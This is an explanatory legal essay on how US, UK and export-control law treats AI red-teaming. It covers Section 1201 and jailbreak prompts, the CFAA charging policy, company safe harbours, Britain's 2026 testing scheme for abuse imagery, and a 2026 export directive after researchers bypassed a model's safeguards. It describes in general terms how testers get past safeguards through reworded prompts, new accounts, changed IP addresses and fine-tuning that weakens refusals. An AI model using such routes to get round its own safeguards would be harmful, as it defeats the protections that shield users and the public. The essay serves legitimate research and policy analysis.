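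In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including a team of academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, proposed widening it to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. They pointed out that the existing exemption covered research on security flaws and might not protect someone testing whether a model discriminates by race. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported enabling the research. Opponents included the companies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which feared the exemption would extend to any disc player containing AI.

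The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) she agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. She considered the obstacles that researchers had described on hosted services such as ChatGPT:

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | The Register's view |
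|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new one after a ban | Not circumvention if the login details are valid; hacking the login system could be |
| Limits on the rate of queries | Spacing queries out, or changing internet address | Probably not circumvention |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Wording a prompt so that the model answers anyway | Not circumvention on the evidence presented |
| The model's safety training | Training it further, which can weaken its refusals | Unlikely to breach the section |

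The Register's reasoning on safeguards matters most for red-teamers. She concluded that jailbreak prompts fall outside the section. A password system admits only people who supply the right information, but an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get past a chatbot's safeguards and produce an answer. Nor did a jailbreak prompt seem to disable anything, since the system processes it like any other prompt. The Register stressed that she was not approving of the conduct, and a user who writes such a prompt may well be breaking the company's terms of service.

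She also thought the evidence pointed to a different cause. The petitioners cited a study that included only limited tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. They also cited an investigation in which Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images. He opened new accounts and finished the work. In both examples the company's control of its own service hindered the researchers, and nobody had given up a project because of section 1201.

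This is a fair reading of the two examples, but it requires evidence that deterred researchers rarely produce, because someone who drops an idea on a lawyer's advice doesn't usually publish an account of it. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) had argued that the many signatures on a letter calling for legal protection showed that a chilling effect was likely. The letter showed that many people were worried, but it didn't show which law worried them.

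The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the office was taking no position on policy and that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, supporters called the reasoning good news because an official body had stated that common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201.

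Researchers may have gained more from this refusal than from an exemption, which would have lasted three years and left the ban on circumvention tools in place. The bans on circumvention and on tools both apply only where a measure effectively controls access. If a chatbot's safeguards are not such a measure, a program that generates jailbreak prompts should not be an illegal tool either. The Register did not reach that conclusion, since the tool ban was not before her. She also based her conclusions on what she called a thin record, and a court hearing a company's lawsuit would not have to follow them.

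The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, according to the National Law Review, so the next set is due in October 2027. The Register invited AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 itself was harming their work, and suggested that Congress might wish to act. In the last round, Weiss filed his petition more than a year before the decision. It is unclear whether anyone has filed a new petition for AI research.

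### The Justice Department's policy on hacking charges

Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, while the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers. The Act's main access offence makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. As with Britain's access offence, a good motive is not a defence.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who searched an official database in return for money. As The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains, the Court held that someone entitled to see the data does not break the Act by looking at it for a bad reason. This reading also protects a red-teamer who uses an ordinary account for something the company dislikes. However, the Court left open whether a written rule can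 limit someone's access without a technical barrier.

The Department of Justice adopted its policy against charging good-faith security research in May 2022. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them.

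Only the first part depends directly on the speaker's purpose. Prosecutors can judge the others mostly from conduct, such as whether the researcher worked on a test machine, copied more data than she needed or told the manufacturer first. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that the conduct must be good-faith research and that the defendant must have intended it to be. An intruder who meant well but was careless would therefore not qualify, nor would a careful one who planned blackmail. The department gives extortion as its example of bad faith.

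This is probably a better test for researchers than a bare purpose requirement, since it gives them something to document. But the word "solely" is awkward because many researchers also want a fee or a reputation, and some want to embarrass a company that has ignored them. Few people would qualify if those count as purposes of the access, but most would if they are only motives. The last part of the definition raises the same difficulty as the encryption exception, because prosecutors could question the good faith of the original test if a researcher publishes an exploit that helps both defenders and criminals.

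Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get approval. These steps could help a researcher before an indictment. The department also told prosecutors that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify a federal charge. This guidance applies to many jailbreakers who hold valid accounts.

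Krebs on Security reported that legal experts still advised researchers to be cautious, because the policy creates no enforceable right. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned that researchers could still face civil liability, and the Act lets companies sue. State prosecutors enforce their own hacking laws and can ignore the policy. The department can also revoke the policy, as it did in 2025 with its policy on journalists' records.

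The definition also leaves a gap for AI research, because it refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability". A jailbreak may count as one, but a finding that a model gives accurate advice about pathogens, or treats job applicants differently by race, may not. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report flaws, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on AI but had not received it.

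The policy could also help a journalist who publishes a leaked test report only if she is suspected of breaking into a computer to obtain it. Even then, it may not apply, because reporting a company's secrets is not clearly research into a security flaw.

### The proposal for an AI safe harbour

While the Copyright Office was considering the petition, researchers asked the companies themselves for protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes this protection for AI research, adapting an earlier idea for research on social media. The paper compares the published policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It also draws on informal discussions among its 23 authors and with colleagues who test AI systems.

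The terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the work that red-teamers do, including jailbreaking. The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several developers already had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security problems such as breaking into other users' accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

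The comparison of policies is solid because anyone could check it at the time, but it describes early 2024. The evidence about fear is weaker. Longpre and his co-authors admitted that their discussions left out people who had decided not to do safety research at all, the group legal risk would have affected most. Some of them also had a stake in the answer, including Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned. They reported that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, which suggests that the written terms made the risk look larger than it usually was.

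Researchers asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorised under the hacking statute. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would either offer appeals against suspensions or let universities and other independent bodies approve researchers in advance.

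The second commitment addresses the problem the Register later identified, that a researcher whom nobody can sue still cannot test a chatbot without access to it. This commitment is also harder for a company to make, because a person planning a crime can claim to be a researcher, and the company must decide before it knows how he will use the answers. Independent approval would help but would favour people at universities over the anonymous hobbyists who find many jailbreaks.

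OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, though the authors still found its scope unclear. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same survey of seven companies.

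### What companies have promised since

Companies have borrowed from the Justice Department's definition. IBM (2025) follows it closely in its policy but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". Including IBM matters because an accurate report of an embarrassing flaw may harm the company's reputation, and researchers cannot tell from the policy whether that would count.

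According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy required researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and barred them from disclosing one publicly without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI selected outside testers through an application process and commissioned their work. Researchers in such a programme have permission to test, but the company decides who takes part and what they test.

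In January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop builds its assistant on another company's model, the shop's promise may not protect a tester from the model's developer.

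The framework in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* goes beyond older policies in two respects. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and to produce unintended answers, even if these would not count as traditional security flaws. It also states that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to common best practice, which is less helpful for AI because little practice is settled.

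HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the AI version. The listed commitments also did not expressly include keeping a researcher's account open, the practical protection that Longpre and his co-authors had wanted.

### Why a company cannot promise immunity from prosecution

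A crime is an offence against the public, so a prosecutor brings the case in the government's name. The company may be the victim, but it is not a party to the case, so it cannot settle the charge or promise that there won't be one. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises not to pursue "civil or criminal action" over good-faith violations of its policy and not to notify law enforcement. This makes prosecutors less likely to hear about the researcher, but if they find out some other way, they can charge her and require GitHub's staff to testify.

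A company's permission can still matter in court if the offence depends on a lack of permission. The hacking statute punishes access without authorisation, and section 1201 defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority. A researcher whom the company authorised in advance can therefore argue that she committed no offence. This defence rests on the wording of the statute and extends only as far as the company's own rights. It would not cover data belonging to someone else, or a request for images that are illegal to produce. Longpre and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested that protection from criminal charges might have to come from legislation.

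A ban on sharing dual-use capability information would probably have no such element. A red-teamer would commit the crime by telling the public how a safeguard fails, even if the developer had invited her to test it. A legislature could exempt disclosures that the developer had approved, but companies would then decide which of their own failures outsiders could lawfully describe.

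## Britain's permission to test AI models for child abuse imagery

A company can invite outsiders to attack its own software, but in Britain it can't permit anyone, including its own staff, to make images of child sexual abuse. Making such an image is a crime even if an AI model generates it. This is a problem for anyone testing an image model, because the direct way to find out whether the model will produce this material is to ask it to. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image and has it on her computer.

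In 2026 Parliament passed an Act giving ministers the power to protect people who test AI models for child abuse imagery. The Act also banned AI tools built to produce such imagery, and extended an older ban on abuse manuals to cover guides to making it with AI.

### The tester's problem

Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, making an indecent photograph of a child, or an image that appears to be one, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted deliberately and knew the result was likely to be an indecent image of a child, but they do not have to prove a sexual motive. A red-teamer who prompts a model for such an image therefore has the required state of mind, even if the only aim is to test whether the model will produce one.

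Possessing these images is a separate offence, which has a defence of "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer claimed he had downloaded images for research. The High Court accepted that academic research could be a legitimate reason, but told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher who had no alternative but to possess the material. This defence might allow an AI tester to keep an image, but it does not apply to making one.

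The defence for making an image is stricter. The defendant must prove that it was necessary for her to make the image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The intelligence agencies have a defence for their own work, and the *Online Safety Act 2023* added one for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A developer's red-teamer could argue that she made an image to prevent later crimes, but she would have to persuade a jury that no other test would have been enough.

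The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, wrote in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that creating or possessing the material was "illegal in all contexts", which overlooks these defences. The Home Office was more accurate in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which said that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The difference is small in practice, because few company lawyers would tell staff to risk ten years in prison and rely on a defence that they would have to prove.

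AISI reported that most companies had instead used "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a developer can check whether a filter blocks a written request before the model generates anything, but that does not show what the model would produce if a request got past the filter.

### The ban on image generators

Offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the adapted models. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the images were already illegal but the adapted models were not. It describes a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, discovered the page.

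In November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426. But each report is a web page, which may contain one image or many, and the number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them showed the most severe abuse. Later evidence of growth is stronger. The foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

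Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence is five years.

Under this wording, the offence depends much more on why a model was made than on why someone has it. A general-purpose image model is not made to produce abuse images, even if someone can misuse it to do so. But once one person has adapted a model for that use, anyone else who keeps a copy for any reason commits the offence unless they have a defence. Germany's hacking-tool offence similarly treats a copy of a criminal's program more severely than a program a researcher wrote.

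The Act defines a "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form". Read literally, this could cover a red-teamer's saved prompts for getting past a model's safeguards. She wrote them to produce child abuse images, although she wanted the images only as evidence of a fault.

The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. That should be true for a company that builds an ordinary image model, but it is less certain for a safety team that deliberately adapts a copy of its model to learn how easily an offender could do the same. The team would probably need to rely on a defence.

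Its best defence would be that it acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Anyone may use this defence, and the act need not have been necessary. Another defence protects people who received a tool unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and a third protects people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. Neither of these helps a red-teamer who knows what she has. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom again have defences for their own work.

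In each case, the defendant has to "prove" the defence. The new offence lacks the provision that eases this burden in terrorism cases, so a court would probably require a tester to show that, more likely than not, her purpose was to prevent crime. By contrast, under the Act, internet service providers do "not commit an offence" if they merely transmit a tool for a user, or if they remove it promptly on discovering what it is.

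### Guides to making the images

Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The original definition excluded guidance on making computer-generated images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found offenders sharing guides to producing abuse images with AI, including one on training models with existing images of victims. Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the offence to guidance on creating these images, and section 76 creates an equivalent offence in Scotland.

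This part of the Act is the closest to a ban on sharing dual-use capability information, although it punishes possession rather than publication. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner of a guide meant to follow it. Having a "legitimate reason" to possess the guide is a defence, which could cover a journalist investigating the people who wrote it or a researcher studying their methods.

A red-teamer who reports only how many tests produced illegal images has not given anyone guidance on making them. But if she records the exact steps so that the developer can reproduce the fault, a prosecutor could call that record guidance, and the developer's engineers would also possess it once she sent it to them. She and the engineers would have to prove that they had a good reason for having it, though their reason would be excellent.

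| Conduct | Main defence open to an ordinary researcher | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Making an abuse image | Making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime | 10 years |
| Possessing an abuse image | Legitimate reason | 5 years |
| Making, possessing or supplying an image generator | Acting for the purpose of preventing, detecting or investigating crime | 5 years |
| Possessing a guide | Legitimate reason | 3 years |

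### Who may test

The government's original bill let ministers authorise tests only to investigate image generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider scheme. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, described it to the House of Lords as a defence for "authorised persons to test and investigate technologies" (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). The scheme is now in sections 111 and 112 of the Act.

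Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give defences to people he or she has authorised to test technology. They may test whether a tool was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary model could be used to create it. The defences can also cover activities "in connection with" testing, which should include keeping records and reporting results to a developer.

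The section does not specify who qualifies. When it announced the scheme, the UK government mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The Home Office added that ministers could authorise officials in their own departments. AISI expected "a small number of organisations" to take part, which suggests ministers do not intend a general licence for qualified researchers.

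Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it. They may also make it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to breach the conditions. The Act leaves open whether a breach would also remove the tester's defence to the underlying crime. The government promised to convene a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at the results.

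The listed offences include making, distributing and possessing abuse images, and possessing image generators or guides. They also cover extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. Ministers can amend the list by regulation, but the scheme covers only testing for material of this kind, so it would not protect an authorised tester who asked the same model for instructions on making a bomb.

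### What is in force

Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April 2026. Its sections on testing took effect on 29 June, but the offences of having an image generator or an AI guide for child abuse imagery take effect only when ministers set a date. On 25 August, the official text still marked those offences as not in force. The Free Press Journal described the ban on adapting models as though it already applied, and ministers may have brought it into force since August.

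The testing sections are in force, but they only allow ministers to create the defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers must then authorise a tester by name or description. The government does not appear to have completed either step, so a red-teamer who relied on the November 2025 announcement would still be exposed to prosecution. If ministers bring the ban on image generators into force before they authorise anyone, testers will for a time face an additional offence with no new protection.

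### The United States

American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess child sexual abuse images, with no general exception for AI testing. It covers pictures of real children, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from photographs of a real child. Someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities has a defence. That defence could help a person who came across an image by accident, but not a team that tests a model hundreds of times and has to keep the results.

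Good motives have not helped journalists either. Larry Matthews, an American radio reporter, was convicted of exchanging child abuse images online, which he said he had done to research a story. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2000, holding that the First Amendment gave him no defence.

The Constitution gives American testers one argument that British testers lack. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without any real child, because the ban also covered material that was not obscene. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his home, though other charges continued and the government appealed. A developer could not safely build a testing programme on these rulings, because it does not know before a test whether the model will reproduce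 a real child's face, and the Wisconsin ruling concerned possession in a home, not an office.

American companies that find abuse images on their services must report them to a national clearing house. Federal law protects companies from most claims over these reports and the evidence they keep, but it does not authorise them to create new images. American developers, like British ones, can test how a model responds to related, lawful requests and can search training data for known abuse images.

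Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued that Congress should give a safe harbour to good-faith red-teamers who test AI models for child abuse imagery. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to remove known abuse images from their training data. Removing them makes a model less likely to produce such images, but developers would still need legal protection to test the finished model.

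### A list or a research defence

An authorised tester can show the police her written authorisation as soon as an investigation begins, so nobody has to decide whether she is a sincere researcher. That question troubled the court in *Atkins*, and Volokh thought juries would answer it badly. It is also harder for an offender to pose as a researcher, because he would have to deceive the government before he started rather than invent an excuse after his arrest.

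The case for a list of authorised testers is unusually strong here because the test itself can do harm. An image based on a real child's face violates that child even if only the tester sees it, and every extra tester is another person who could leak it. Getting a chatbot to give bad legal advice in a test does not harm anyone in this way.

Limiting who may test hinders independent researchers and reporters. A journalist who hears that a popular app produces abuse images can interview people who have seen them, or ask an authorised charity to investigate, but she cannot safely check the claim herself. If the charity is busy, or depends on the app's owner for funding, the public may not find out. Parliament could have allowed more people to test, as it did for some other material in the same Act. The Act's new offences of possessing or publishing pornography that shows strangulation, among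 other things, took effect on 6 November 2026, with a defence for anyone who can prove a legitimate reason (PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026)).

Unlisted researchers in Britain still have the older defences, but the list could weaken the most important of them. Under that defence, a person who makes an abuse image must prove that making it was necessary to prevent crime. Once authorised testers exist, a prosecutor can argue that the researcher should have left the work to them. Parliament could prevent this by stating that the scheme does not affect existing defences.

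Ministers would also have considerable control over what the public learns. The Home Office described individual authorisations as essentially "a contractual or regulatory process" that did not need parliamentary approval. Section 111 contains no criteria for choosing testers and no right of appeal for those refused. Ministers could make confidentiality a condition, so a charity that found a serious fault in a product might have to choose between publishing a warning and keeping its authorisation. Belgian security researchers already face a similar choice. British regulations could avoid this by letting testers publish their results, without images or instructions, once the developer has had time to respond.

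The scheme does not require anyone to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A developer that would rather not know what its model can do may never apply for authorisation, and under this scheme an outsider who wants to test the model needs the government's permission.

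## Export controls and the exemption for published research

American export rules protect information that is public or soon will be, regardless of who shares it or why, whereas Britain's testing scheme protects people whom ministers have approved. If such export rules applied to bicycle locks, the locksmith could post his video publicly even if he hoped it would lead to thefts, but he might need a licence to explain the flaw privately to the lock's foreign manufacturer.

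### When sharing information counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. An engineer can therefore export technology by describing it in an email.

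A researcher can also export technology without contacting anyone abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Explaining a controlled process to a Chinese student in Boston may therefore need the same licence as sending it to Beijing. US permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

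Exporting most information to most countries requires no licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and it can also require a licence based on who will use something or for what purpose. Someone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose civil fines without proving a guilty state of mind.

J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison under the parallel rules for military technology. He had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project, and he received a four-year sentence. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of munitions.

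### Published information and fundamental research

Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through public libraries or at open conferences counts. Posting on a public website also counts, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a national laboratory in California. Submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm qualifies too if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

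A second exclusion covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so a professor can discuss unfinished results with foreign students. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, such research qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

Researchers can lose this exclusion by agreeing to secrecy. Berkeley Lab, another national laboratory, warns its staff that the exclusion does not apply if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they have accepted limits on the citizenship of the team. If a red-teamer accepts a company's disclosure rules and promises to keep a flaw confidential for 90 days, her unpublished results may lose the exclusion until the promise expires, because she may not be free to publish them before then.

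The exclusion also protects only what comes out of the research. A note in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explains that the exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to researchers so they can do the work. For example, a foreign scientist may be free to read a paper about a controlled machine but not the manual she would need to repeat the experiment.

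The effect on a researcher depends on how she shares her findings, assuming they concern something on the control list:

| How she shares the findings | Does she need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Posts them on a public website | Usually not |
| Sends a paper to a foreign journal | No, if she intends it to become public |
| Discusses them with foreign colleagues on an open university project | No, if the team is free to publish |
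| Reports them privately to a foreign manufacturer and agrees never to publish | Possibly, unless a special exception applies |

Like other clear exemptions, these rules let researchers check in advance whether they are covered. But they give the least protection to a private report that lets a manufacturer fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. They are also based on the assumption that the government has no interest in controlling information once it is published, although publishing a dangerous secret may be the most harmful thing a person could do with it.

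The Commerce Department excludes some published material from the exemption. Published encryption software remains controlled unless it meets certain conditions under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). A later exclusion covers computer files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

### Bernstein, Junger and encryption code

In the early 1990s the US government controlled encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995.

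The Commerce Department took over most encryption controls the following year. Its rules let people send source code abroad in a printed book but not on a disk or over the internet. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions.

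The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code publicly if they notified officials. A judge dismissed the case in 2003. EFF, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein, fairly credits its challenge with helping to establish that "code is speech", although the panel's withdrawn ruling is not binding precedent.

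Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting decision. He wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed copy of a textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have good reason to regulate code because of what the code does when run, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

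Neither case settled whether the Constitution would stop the Commerce Department from narrowing the exclusion for published information. Researchers therefore rely mainly on a regulation that the department can amend, as it did for the gun files.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Private reporting caused a larger dispute a decade later. About forty countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they agreed to restrict trade in hacking technology, largely because European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

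The new controls covered products for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The term meant software that evades or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. A detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

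In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required licences for every country except Canada. The agency assured researchers that they could still publish their findings. But researchers usually tell the manufacturer first, and the manufacturer may be abroad or employ foreign engineers. A researcher who found a flaw in a Korean phone might have been free to publish it, where criminals could read it, but have needed a licence to report it privately to the company.

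After hundreds of mostly critical comments, BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, was one of the outside experts who helped the American delegation. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

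The first of these carve-outs covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Purpose matters again under this rule, but it is much easier to prove because it is tied to a recipient. An email to the manufacturer's security team, for example, is good evidence that the sender wanted the vulnerability repaired. The second carve-out covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it.

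The carve-outs do not obviously help a researcher who privately shares an exploit with a journalist or a rival researcher, because neither is responsible for fixing the flaw. They also apply to technology, not to finished attack tools. The United States put its version into effect in 2022 and added a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports. An exporter cannot use that exception if she knows or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

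The Wassenaar members aimed a rule at spyware companies and took four years to correct it with an exemption. A law restricting information about AI safeguards would need a similar exemption from the start, and its drafters would have to decide who is responsible for fixing a vulnerability. If an app uses another company's model, both the app's developer and the model's developer may need the report.

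### The Dutch dispute over bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, completed experiments on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led similar work at the University of Wisconsin. An American advisory board first recommended that both teams publish without key details. In March 2012 it supported publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six.

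The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April. *Science* published the paper in June. Kawaoka's paper went to *Nature*, a British journal, without a comparable licensing dispute.

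Erasmus sued to establish that Fouchier had not needed a licence. A district court ruled against Erasmus in September 2013, holding that his experiments had a practical aim and so were not basic research. The court also rejected the argument that his results were in the public domain because he had used published methods. In 2015 an appeals court set this ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence, because Erasmus had already received one and no longer had an interest in the outcome.

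The district court applied the European definition fairly, since the definition excludes work directed primarily at a specific practical aim and Fouchier wanted to help the world prepare for a pandemic. But this definition makes the exemption weakest for research meant to protect people. AI red-teaming nearly always has a practical aim, so it would rarely qualify. The American exclusion suits safety research much better because it depends on whether researchers ordinarily publish such results and are free to do so. The Dutch government could also require a licence because a manuscript is not yet public when its author sends it to a journal. The American rule on submissions avoids this problem.

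### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

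On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

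Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to semiconductor exporters about particular buyers in China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth. A letter also makes any later breach easier to prosecute as wilful, because the company can hardly claim not to have known the rule.

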